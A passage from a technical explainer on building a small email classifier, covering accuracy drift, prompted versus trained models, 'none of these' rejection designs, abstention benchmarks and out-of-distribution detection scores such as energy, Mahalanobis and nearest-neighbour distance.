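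By contrast, the classifiers in *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), which sorted news articles for a study of economic policy uncertainty, did hardly any worse on later articles. Those trained on articles up to 2005 did about as well on articles from 2006 to 2012 as classifiers trained and tested on random articles from the whole period. What counts as discussing uncertainty probably changes less over time than what interests a forum. Similarly, a classifier for "Is this email from a colleague?" should stay accurate longer than one for "Does this need a reply?"

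How quickly a classifier loses accuracy also depends on the type of model. Holzinger and Colletti trained models to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and the subjects of research abstracts from 2000 to 2025. Each model learned from all the texts up to some date and then classified later ones. They found that the models that were most accurate on texts from their own period tended to lose accuracy fastest, because they relied on specific features that soon changed. When the researchers left a pretrained language model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, accuracy was lower at first but fell more gradually.

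Language models in general show the same pattern. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), models did best on texts from years close to those of their training data, and their performance dropped more on later texts than on earlier ones.

### Does a prompted model suffer less?

A written description often still works for new kinds of text. A language model that follows Ines's description can recognise a rehearsal plan as an appointment, while a logistic regression trained on her spring mail has no weight for "rehearsal". Research on phishing offers some evidence of this. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a method in which language models answer set questions about an email, and a classifier uses their answers instead of the words. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that a classifier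 trained only on traditional phishing and harmless emails reached an F1 of 91% on personalised phishing emails written by language models, which were worded differently but had the same intent to deceive.

However, prompting doesn't guarantee this. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters classified emails from several sources as spam or legitimate. Without any training on the task, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.79 on one collection and 0.44 on another. These models are now old and small, so current ones may vary less between collections.

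Training on varied data can also work better than prompting. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model trained on several collections of hate speech generally did better on a collection that wasn't in its training data than the same model given only instructions. So the main weakness of Ines's logistic regression is probably its narrow training data, which someone with 20 labels can't avoid.

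Label shift can affect both kinds of model, because the only properties of the model in the precision calculation are its recall and false-positive rate. A trained model may be slightly easier to correct, since lowering b adjusts all its probabilities at once, while a language model that only writes a class name has no probabilities to adjust.

Neither a prompted model nor a trained one detects from the emails that Ines has changed her mind, but the prompted model is easier to update. She can add "The school bulletin is important" to the prompt and remove any example that contradicts it. With a trained model, she would have to correct the old labels and retrain, and one or two corrected labels might not be enough.

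Ines shouldn't rely on a language model to infer from events in her life that her wishes have changed. HorizonBench tests this with simulated users who mention events such as a career change without stating their new preferences. All 25 models in the main test were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and their mistakes favoured the outdated preference. Li and colleagues then gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 27% to 49% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 69%. These improvements are more relevant to Ines than the scores themselves, which are low partly because the benchmark keeps only questions that five other models got wrong without the user's history.

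A new class is also easier to add to a prompt than to a trained model. If Ines wants a folder for her tenants, she can add its name and a description to the prompt. A trained model needs examples of the new class, and in the hydropower study by Yoon and colleagues it needed more than a handful.

These advantages matter most when Ines has noticed what changed and can say clearly what she wants. If the prompted model runs on a company's servers, an update can also change its answers even though her emails, wishes and prompt have stayed the same. A small model on her own computer doesn't carry this risk.

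## Offering the classifier a "none of these" answer

Revising the class descriptions keeps a classifier current, but it doesn't help with the hospital's message to Mr Haugen, which belongs to neither of Ines's classes. If the classifier can only answer "important" or "unimportant", it will misclassify this message and every other input that fits neither class, so its detection rate for such inputs is 0%, however good the model is.

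The classifier's probabilities don't reveal the error either. A logistic regression or a typed decision model divides 100% among the available classes. If "important" gets 95%, it fits the email much better than "unimportant" does, but both may fit badly. Ines therefore has to let the classifier decline to choose a class, which she can do in three ways.

### Three designs and one email

Ines can have the model choose among "important", "unimportant" and "none of these". She can instead ask a separate yes-or-no question about each class, such as "Does this email fit the description of 'important'?", and treat two noes as a rejection. Or she can first ask whether either description fits, and have the model choose a class only if the answer is yes.

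These designs can give different results even if the model's probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model gives the hospital's message a 45% probability of being important, because it confirms an appointment, and a 15% probability of being unimportant, because it looks like an automatic notice. That leaves 40% for neither.

| Design | What the model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "None" option in the menu | important 45%, unimportant 15%, none 40% | important |
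| A question for each class | important: 45% yes; unimportant: 15% yes | rejected |
| A first question about fit | 60% yes; then important 75%, unimportant 25% | important |

Only the separate questions give the right result here. The menu picks the most likely option, and "important" beats "none" by five points. The separate questions require one class to reach 50%, and neither does. The first question accepts the email because the two classes add up to 60%. If the message had looked a little more like an automatic notice, with 35% for "important" and 25% for "unimportant", the menu would have rejected it too, but the first question would still have accepted it.

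The designs can differ only in this direction if the probabilities are consistent, the cut-off is 50% and an email can belong to only one class. If the first question rejects an email, "none" has a probability above 50%, so it is also the most probable option on the menu. Whenever "none" is the most probable option on the menu, no class can be above 50%, so the separate questions also reject the email. The separate questions therefore detect at least as many emails that fit no class as the other designs do, but also wrongly reject at least as many that fit one.

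Real models are less consistent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev about 160 texts, each with exactly one of three labels. Jev's probabilities from the three separate yes-or-no questions added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. For the same label, the yes-or-no probability and the menu probability differed by 0.09 on average. When asked whether either of two labels applied, Jev gave a probability about 0.14 lower than the sum of its probabilities for the two. With Jev, the separate questions would therefore probably reject fewer emails than in the calculation above, and a first question about fit would probably reject more.

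Asking a separate question about each class adds little work when there are only two classes. Jev accepts several questions in one request, and in the same experiments, combining them changed its answers no more than repeating a request did. For long lists of classes, Tang and Zheng report that the vendor describes a mixed procedure, which scores each option independently and then makes a choice. But yes-or-no questions can be harder for a language model than multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 84.7% on a set of multiple-choice exam questions and 59.5% on a true-or-false version.

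A small trained model can't use separate questions in this way without examples of emails that fit neither class. If Ines trained one logistic regression to recognise important emails and another to recognise unimportant ones, both would learn from the same 20 labels with yes and no swapped. Whenever one gave 30%, the other would give 70%, so they could never both reject an email. She could add a third class and label some misdirected emails for it, but the model would mainly recognise other misdirected emails with similar words. A language model compares the email with each description, so it can answer no to both questions.

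### Requests outside a list of 150

A widely used test set for rejection consists of short requests to a digital assistant. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* because existing text-classification data contained only texts that belonged to some class. It covers 150 types of request, such as checking a bank balance, from ten areas. Clinc, the company behind it, provides 100 training requests and 30 test requests for each type, plus 1,000 test requests that fit none of the types. Other researchers later named it CLINC150.

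*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) used it to compare Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019. Claude's prompt listed the 150 types and allowed "out of scope" as an answer, but contained no examples. RoBERTa and a logistic regression learned from the full training set, which included 250 out-of-scope requests.

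| System | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Covered requests put in the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 36.4% | 1.0% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 58.1% | 0.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without examples | 85.6% | 3.5% | 89.2% |

The false-rejection rates in the table follow from the detection rates and F1 scores that Rodrigues and Vas report. These rates show that part of Claude's lead came from rejecting requests more freely. RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 11 of the 4,500 covered requests, so there was room to lower its threshold, which would have raised its detection rate. We can't tell from the published scores how close that rate would have come to Claude's.

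Apart from rejection errors, Claude also put about 7% of the covered requests in the wrong class, compared with about 4% for RoBERTa.

Over all 5,500 test requests, Claude's accuracy was 88.5% and RoBERTa's 89.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This tie depends on the unusually large share of out-of-scope requests (18%). If only 2% of requests were out of scope, the same error rates would give Claude an accuracy of about 89% and RoBERTa 95%.

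Ines can't reproduce RoBERTa's results, because nobody labels 100 examples per class for a personal classifier. With five examples per type, a simple program that copied the label of the most similar example was only 64% accurate. Claude's results are easier to reproduce, since they required only a list of classes. They may be slightly inflated, though, because CLINC150 has been public since 2019 and Claude may have seen it in training.

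Rodrigues and Vas also divided the 150 request types between two imaginary apps, with 75 each. A RoBERTa model trained on the first app's requests was right 96.8% of the time on that app and 0% of the time on the other, because it could answer only with the first app's types, none of which fit the second app's requests. Claude, whose prompt listed the types for whichever app was in use, was right about 94% of the time on both.

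### Jev on menus without the right answer

A "none" option helps only if the model chooses it when none of the other options is right. In the contact-centre study mentioned at the beginning, most typed decision models seldom did. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) studied this problem in Jev, using mostly arithmetic so that nobody could dispute the right answer.

In one test, Jev had to answer arithmetic problems by choosing among three numbers and "None". When the right number was among the choices, Jev chose it on 99 of 100 problems. When a wrong number replaced it, Jev chose "None" on only 7. For example, 674 + 27 − 60 equals 641, but when the numbers offered were 642, 639 and 644, Jev chose 639.

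However, Jev rejected all three wrong numbers on 99 of the 100 problems when Zhong and colleagues asked about each number separately, using its built-in yes-or-no question type. When they asked the same questions as menus with the options "true" and "false", it rejected all three on only 27.

On the original menu, "None" tended to get a higher probability when the right number was missing, though it was rarely the most probable answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore rejected every menu on which "None" had a probability of at least 3%, a threshold they had chosen on 20 separate problems. This raised correct rejections from 7% to 79% and lowered correct choices only from 99% to 97%. Other tasks may need a very different threshold.

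On some tasks, Jev reliably rejects menus that lack the right answer. When the prompt supplied the result of the calculation, Jev rejected every menu that lacked it. It made no mistakes on 64 problems about a refund policy and 64 about eligibility rules, whether or not the menu included the right answer. For single multiplications, it rejected 98% of menus without the right answer. It did much worse when a task combined several steps of arithmetic, rejecting 24% of such menus for purchase totals and 11% for stock counts.

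Near misses were especially hard to reject. On stock counts, Jev rejected 20% of menus when the numbers were off by one to five, but 88% when they were off by about 200. Renaming the option to "Other" or "None of the above" made almost no difference.

The menus themselves weren't the problem, since Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, made no mistakes on the arithmetic problems or the purchase totals, whether or not the right number was on the menu.

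Sorting email seldom requires arithmetic, so the 7% is a poor guide to how Ines's classifier would behave. The refund-policy problems are closer to her task. Her classifier could still have difficulty with near misses, since Mr Haugen's operation differs from one of her own appointments in little more than the name.

### Rejection on ordinary texts

*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested Jev, the small open decision model Laya and the older language model Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary texts. The models received each text with two menus, both of which included a "none" option. One menu contained the right class, and the other had a wrong class in its place. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-rejection rate.

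| Texts (and number of classes on the menu) | Jev | Laya | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles by topic (3) | 74% / 3% | 94% / 7% | 69% / 3% |
| Encyclopaedia entries by subject (13) | 82% / 2% | 85% / 29% | 25% / 0% |
| Short texts by emotion (5) | 53% / 25% | 67% / 46% | 35% / 20% |

Jev did far better on news and encyclopaedia entries than on arithmetic, but it still accepted a wrong class for 26% of the news articles whose right class was missing. A classifier can also be accurate but bad at rejection. On the encyclopaedia entries, Jev and Qwen2.5-7B both chose the right class 97% of the time when it was offered, but when it was missing, Jev detected this 82% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 25%.

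The benchmark also used 100 out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. A search program filled the menu for each request with the most similar types. As the menu grew from two types to ten, Jev's detection rate fell from 84% to 75% and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 85% to 63%, perhaps because a longer menu is more likely to include a plausible wrong answer. Laya's detection rate rose from 83% to 99%, but with ten types it also rejected 49% of the covered requests.

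Detecting that no option fits is harder when the wrong options closely resemble the right one. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models on 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each of which cites an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five short summaries described the earlier court's decision, or answer "none". In 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case. Six language models wrongly chose a summary for 38% to 86% of these passages. Jev did so for 30%, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the passages whose right summary was available, compared with less than 8% for each language model. Demir ran the language models with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened some of their results.

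On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong summary for 18.4% of all passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if the decision model pplx-decider gave the same one, that fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Ines could try something similar with a single model by asking it both the menu question and the separate questions, then setting aside any email where the answers disagree.

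She shouldn't expect an "unsure" option to do the same job as "none of these". *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gave Jev an option to pass questions it could not answer reliably to a stronger model. On 738 real tasks, Jev made 40 errors without this option. With the option, Jev chose it for only three of those 40 tasks.

### Exam questions and questions without an answer

Language models had trouble choosing "none" before typed decision models existed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on multiple-choice exam questions whose right answers had been replaced with "None of the above". Scores typically fell by 30% to 50%, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, going from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, scores stayed close to the originals. People find such questions harder too. In a study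 the paper cites, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "None of the above" was the right answer.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. In a similar experiment, *None of the Others* (2025) found that accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5%, depending on the model.

The wording of the option affects some models' detection rates. GPT-4o mini detected 38% of the missing answers when the option read "Answer not found", and 48% when it read "None of the above". In the benchmark with ordinary texts, replacing a general "none" description with one that referred to emotions raised Laya's detection rate on the emotion texts by 25 percentage points, but left Jev's and Qwen2.5-7B's unchanged. Class names can also affect detection. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers replaced the names of the encyclopaedia classes with codes such as "option_003"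 and kept the descriptions. These comparisons used only about 20 texts per task, so the figures are very uncertain.

Tam and colleagues found the smallest losses in mathematics. They think this is because a model calculates the answer first and then finds that it isn't on the list, whereas in a subject like business ethics it has to compare the options. This would also explain why the reasoning model solved all of Zhong and colleagues' arithmetic menus.

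However, reasoning doesn't improve every kind of rejection. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined to answer, such as questions with a false premise or missing information. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them 24% worse on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

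An email that fits no class is more like an exam question whose right answer is missing from the list than like a question with no answer. The model can identify the email as a hospital's confirmation of an operation for a Mr Haugen, then check whether either class description covers it. Ines could ask for these two steps, in that order, in her prompt. This should help for the same reason that calculating first helps in mathematics, but the exam results are only indirect evidence for email.

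### Vague and overlapping descriptions

The emotion texts had the worst results in the benchmark with ordinary texts, probably because the six classes (sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise) overlap. If "love" isn't an option, "joy" may still fairly describe a loving message, so a model that chooses it isn't clearly wrong. Tam and colleagues left out exam questions with this problem. In one of them, removing the right answer, "a fetus", made "an embryo", the stage just before, a reasonable choice.

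Overlapping classes also cause errors when no class is missing. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, compared 41 open models but didn't test whether they could reject texts that fit no class. On a set of requests to voice assistants, the most common error for 21 of the models was confusing "play music" with "music query".

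When classes overlap, a "none" option can lead to wrong rejections. Suppose Ines splits "important" into several classes, including "appointments" and "health", and her dentist sends a reminder. A model might give each of these two classes 32%, "none" 35% and the remaining classes 1% combined. The classifier would then reject the reminder, even though the model gives a 64% probability that it belongs to one of the two classes. Asking first whether the text fits any class would avoid this mistake. Asking about each class separately might well give both a high probability, since the reminder fits both, and Ines would then need a rule for choosing between them. She could also avoid the problem by merging the two classes or by stating which one takes precedence.

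Vague descriptions have the opposite effect. A catch-all class such as "everything else" leaves no emails for "none", and a description that is slightly too broad takes some of the emails that belong there. Ines wrote that "important" covers appointments, and Mr Haugen's operation is an appointment, so a model that files the email under "important" has followed her description correctly. All three designs would give this result if the model applied the description literally.

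She can fix this by writing "appointments for me or my son" and adding both their names to the prompt. Without the names, there may be nothing to show that Mr Haugen isn't a member of her family.

Ines could also describe "none", for example as "emails meant for somebody else". That would probably catch the hospital's message, the minutes for another Ines and the debt notice to the previous tenant. But "none" would then be an ordinary class that some texts don't fit, such as the page of garbled characters, so she should add "or anything that fits neither description".

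## Measuring how unlike the examples a text is

A "none" answer depends on the model detecting that no description fits. OOD detection instead measures how much a new text differs from the classifier's examples and rejects the texts that differ most. Most of its methods come from image recognition. Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2025) point out in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* that most need many examples. Ines has ten or twenty, which is too few for some of the best-known scores.

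### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and it is still competitive. A detector using this score accepts an email with a 99% probability of being important, but may reject one whose two class probabilities are 51% and 49%.

These probabilities leave out some of what the classifier computed. A neural classifier first gives each class k a number z_k, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

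p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …).

If a classifier gives an email logits of 12 for "important" and 10 for "unimportant", the probability of "important" is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. A second email with logits of 2 and 0 also gets 0.88, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. But the first email's higher logits may mean that it has more of the features the classifier associates with its classes.

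The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps this information:

E = −log(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …).

The logarithm is 12.1 for the first email and 2.1 for the second. Negating these gives energies of −12.1 and −2.1, so the second email has the higher energy and the detector rejects it first.

Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not directly make meaningful. Training rewards only correct probabilities, and adding 10 to both logits leaves those unchanged. Energy is useless for a two-class logistic regression like the one described earlier. Such a model has a single score z, equivalent to logits of z and 0, so its energy is highest when z is very negative. The detector would therefore first reject the emails that are most clearly unimportant, such as the shoe sale.

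### Distance from the examples

Other scores compare embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, measures how far an email's embedding x is from the average embedding μ of a class:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the examples vary in each dimension and which dimensions vary together. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, unrelated to each other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An email 1 away from the average in the first dimension is one standard deviation out, while an email 0.5 away in the second dimension is five standard deviations out. The second email therefore counts as much stranger, even though its ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the average is smaller.

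Ten examples are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix. MiniLM, a small embedding model, represents each text as 384 numbers, so the matrix has 73,920 distinct entries. Ten examples can vary in at most nine directions around their average. The estimated variance in the other 375 directions is zero, so the distance formula would divide by zero.

There are two common ways around this. One is to estimate only the 384 separate variances and ignore how the dimensions vary together. The other, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

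Σ = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α v I,

where Σ̂ is the estimate, v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the result ranks emails exactly as Euclidean distance does. The fewer the examples, the closer to 1 α usually has to be.

It is hard to predict how much this reduces accuracy. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with Euclidean distance on 10,000 harmless texts and 2,000 toxic ones. But *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that moving from Mahalanobis towards Euclidean distance improved AUROC in most of the cases tested, by up to 0.08. When Mahalanobis distance divides by very small variances, it magnifies noise in directions that may be unrelated to how a text differs from the examples.

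Ines could estimate the covariance from her 1,000 stored emails, since this doesn't require labels. However, some of those emails fit no class, so the score would measure how unusual an email is for her mailbox, not for her classes.

The distance to the nearest example avoids the covariance matrix altogether:

d(x) = min over i of ‖x − x_i‖,

where x_1, x_2 and so on are the examples. Sun and colleagues applied a version of this to deep networks in 2022. It works with any number of examples, but the result depends heavily on which ones Ines happened to label. If the dentist's reminder is among them, the hospital's message to Mr Haugen is close to it and the detector accepts it. Without the reminder, the detector might reject the same message, although it fits her classes no better or worse than before.

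This score is directly related to the earlier estimates of what a sample leaves unseen. A detector that rejects every email beyond a certain distance will wrongly reject any covered email that has no example within that distance. If five of Ines's ten examples have no other example within that distance, the detector would wrongly reject about half of her covered mail.

### Likelihood under a language model

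A language model can also score a text by how predictable its words are:

−(1/L) × (log p(w_1) + log p(w_2 | w_1) + … + log p(w_L | w_1, …, w_(L−1))).

Each term is the log probability of a word (strictly, a token) given the words before it, and L is the number of words. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. If the model gave every word a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8.

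Perplexity under a general language model doesn't take Ines's examples into account, so it measures how unusual an email is for text in general. The hospital's confirmation uses standard phrases and would score as ordinary. Her sister's invitation, in rhyming Portuguese, would probably have a higher perplexity.

One remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the model on covered texts and compare the two models' likelihoods. The effect of words that are predictable in any text then largely cancels out. Ganguly and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive for many uses. Ten emails are also too few for fine-tuning.

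### What Ines can compute

| Score | What it requires | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Class probabilities | Works, but doesn't measure fit |
| Energy | Logits | Computable, but the level may mean little |
| Mahalanobis, full covariance | Embeddings of many texts | Not computable |
| Mahalanobis, simplified | Embeddings | Computable, often close to Euclidean distance |
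| Distance to the nearest example | Embeddings | Computable, but depends on the choice of examples |
| Likelihood | Probabilities of the email's own words | Computable, but ignores the examples |

A commercial interface may not provide some of these inputs. Typed decision models return class probabilities, but Ines can't calculate the energy from them because converting logits to probabilities removes their overall level. Some language models provide probabilities for the words they write but not for the words in the email they read. Distances are the easiest to obtain, since the embeddings don't have to come from the classifier. MiniLM, which has only 22 million parameters, can compute them on an ordinary computer.

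### Far cases and near cases

Researchers distinguish far cases, such as a text on another topic or in another genre, from near cases, such as a text from a neighbouring category. *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on machine learning texts, for which music would be a far case and theoretical computer science a near one. For Ines, the page of garbled characters is far and Mr Haugen's operation is near.

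*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using a language model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. The near cases were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the far cases were casual chats. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the detection rate when the detector wrongly rejects 5% of BBC articles.

| Score | Other news (near) | Casual chats (far) |
|---|---|---|
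| Perplexity of the summary | 0.42 / 22% | 0.78 / 53% |
| Distance to the nearest examples | 0.54 / 1% | 0.99 / 97% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.69 / 8% | 1.00 / 100% |
| AP-OOD | 0.97 / 87% | 1.00 / 100% |

The last row is the paper's own method, which uses attention pooling. The older distance scores average the embeddings of all the words in a text, which can hide differences. For example, if every normal text has two words with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every foreign text has two with embeddings (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both kinds average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Attention pooling learns to give some words more weight than others, which preserves the difference.

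The method learned these weights from 100,000 articles, so the 87% is weak evidence of what Ines could achieve. It also did much worse with a model that translates English into French, where its average detection rate over eight kinds of foreign text was about 30% at best.

The near cases in the table are also not what Ines means by no-class inputs. A CNN article is still news, and a good summariser should handle it. Flagging it was useful because, in an earlier study, a summariser trained on BBC articles had responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". For Ines, the equivalent would be flagging an ordinary statement because it came from a new bank.

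Balachandran tested a case closer to a missing class. With a model trained on short film reviews, distance scores separated newsgroup posts from reviews with an AUROC of about 0.93. With a newsgroup classifier that had never seen the group on Mac hardware, three scores reached only 0.51 to 0.60 on posts from that group. A simple model trained with labelled examples of those posts reached 0.88. The posts therefore contained distinguishing information, but a detector built only from the other groups could not identify which differences to use.

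### Several clusters per class

Results on near cases are poor partly because a single average can describe a class badly. Ines's "important" class includes appointments and messages from relatives, so its average embedding lies somewhere between the two and may be close to neither.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) divides each class into two clusters. Each cluster's radius is the average distance of its members from its centre, plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those distances. The detector accepts a text if it falls within the radius of at least one cluster.

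When the classifier knew three quarters of a set of 77 types of banking request, this method had an F1 of 86.5 for rejection, compared with 69.4 for the best older method. The unknown types were also banking requests, so they were similar to the known ones. When the classifier knew only a quarter of the types, the scores were 94.0 and 86.6. This second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a program that rejected everything would have had an F1 of about 86 if about three quarters of the test requests were of unknown types.

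The complete system was also worse at sorting requests of known types. With three quarters of the types known, its average F1 on those was 70.3, compared with 86.4 for one of the older methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small models that sort requests after the rejection step. Those models could be replaced.

Their training data had roughly 100 requests per type. If Ines split ten emails into two classes with two clusters each, each cluster would have two or three emails. She could compute a centre, but the radius would be little more than a guess.

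### Does "near" always mean hard?

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector, even with plenty of data. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested models that classify program code. Detectors set to accept 95% of the familiar code rejected only 5% to 16% of the unfamiliar code. Random rejection would have rejected 5%.

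Similarity to the familiar texts doesn't perfectly predict how hard a text is to detect, either. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods on images containing foreign objects or marks. The methods detected these objects and marks more easily when they looked more like the part of the image the model relied on. Ines therefore can't assume that a detector that catches a subtle case will also catch every stranger one.

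### Results with five or ten examples per class

The most relevant few-shot results for text come from *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), which used 15 types of banking request with five examples each, plus 1,000 test requests that fitted none of the types. The figures after "±" are standard deviations over ten random choices of examples. The false-rejection rates are calculated from the published detection rates and precision.

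| Method | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Covered requests put in the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example by shared words | 61% ± 3 | 3% | 59% |
| Nearest example by embedding | 90% ± 1 | 10% | 64% |
| The same, with embeddings fine-tuned on the examples | 92% ± 2 | 19% | 78% |
| Highest class probability | 93% ± 3 | 17% | 80% |
| Nearest example by pairwise comparison | 95% ± 1 | 7% | 89% |

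The last method puts the new request and an example into a model together, and the model estimates the probability that they belong to the same class. It does this for every example and rejects the request if the highest probability is too low. Comparing pairs also makes better use of a few labels, since five important and five unimportant emails would give 40 ordered pairs from the same class and 50 from different classes. Results improved further because the model was first trained on a large collection of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

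These detection rates are higher than Ines should expect. Most of the no-class requests had nothing to do with banking, so they were far cases. The researchers also chose the cut-offs using 100 other no-class requests and 300 covered ones, which is much more data than she has. They had 75 examples, five for each of 15 types, and the results would probably vary more with only ten examples.

Adding examples can lower the detection rate. On the full set of 150 request types, going from five to ten examples per type lowered the pairwise method's detection rate from 90% to 83%. It also lowered the false-rejection rate from about 11% to 4%, so the detector was accepting more texts overall, whether or not they fit a class. Adding examples can never increase a text's distance to the nearest one, so a nearest-example detector with a fixed cut-off accepts more texts of both kinds.

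Something similar can happen with images. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), one few-shot method detected fewer images that fit no class when it had four examples per class than when it had one. The paper suggests that the extra examples made the classifier overconfident. Fang and colleagues make up for the lack of examples with text prompts that represent both the known classes and everything else. This resembles giving a language model class descriptions and a "none" option.

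### The objection that these scores answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores won't solve the problem. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution. Probability scores instead measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its classes to choose, and distance scores measure whether the input has unusual features. These three properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

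One experiment on distances used a classifier trained only on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It could separate these three classes without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Its features for dogs therefore largely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. No other distance calculated from the same features could have done much better.

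Even when the features contain the difference, the detector has to find it among many irrelevant ones. In four image models, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar images from a particular set of foreign ones. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what the foreign images will be.

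Probability scores fail in two ways. An input can be familiar but ambiguous, such as a photo of objects from two known classes. Li and colleagues found that the highest class probability and similar scores separated such photos from photos of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An input can also be unfamiliar but easy to classify. A small model trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it labeled real trucks.

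Ines's mail could produce both errors. If her dentist sends an offer for tooth whitening, the classifier may give "important" and "unimportant" similar probabilities, although the email clearly belongs to one of them once she has decided whether such offers matter to her. The hospital's message to Mr Haugen looks so much like an appointment email that the classifier may give "important" a probability of 95%.

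Li and colleagues also tested a BART language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When set to wrongly reject 5% of pairs like the model's training examples, four probability-based scores detected only 4% to 5% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions, and 12% to 17% of pairs based on questions about Wikipedia articles.

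The caption pairs come from a different source, but they are covered inputs because they have the same three possible labels. Someone looking for texts that fit no class would want the detector to accept them. The Wikipedia pairs are better evidence of failure, because they come from a task with a different question.

### Remedies that fell short

Li and colleagues examined the usual remedies and found that none removed the underlying problem:

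| Remedy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Adding a distance score to a probability score | Helped on some foreign images, but not consistently |
| Larger models with more training data | Helped slowly; over 5% error remained in a hard case, even for a simple classifier trained on both kinds of image |
| Averaging over many plausible models | Became less useful as the training data grew |
| Modelling the familiar data directly | A better model could be a worse detector |

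Averaging over plausible models relies on the models disagreeing about foreign inputs. As the training data grows, the models become more alike, even though foreign inputs are as common as before. With ten examples, Ines would have the opposite problem, because many plausible classifiers would fit her labels but disagree about much of her ordinary mail.

The last row is the most surprising, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose that familiar and foreign inputs are numbers from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. Under a perfect model of the familiar numbers, −2 is as unlikely as 2, and a detector that rejects the least likely numbers has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly put the centre far below zero would describe the familiar numbers very badly, but the detector's AUROC would rise to 0.92, because larger numbers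 would be less likely under that model and foreign numbers tend to be larger.

Likelihood scores can also penalise items from a varied class. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks each breed would typically score a dog as 100 times more foreign than a cat, because each dog breed is rarer. In Ines's inbox, newsletters may come in a few standard forms while important emails come in hundreds. Filtering by likelihood could then reject her important emails first.

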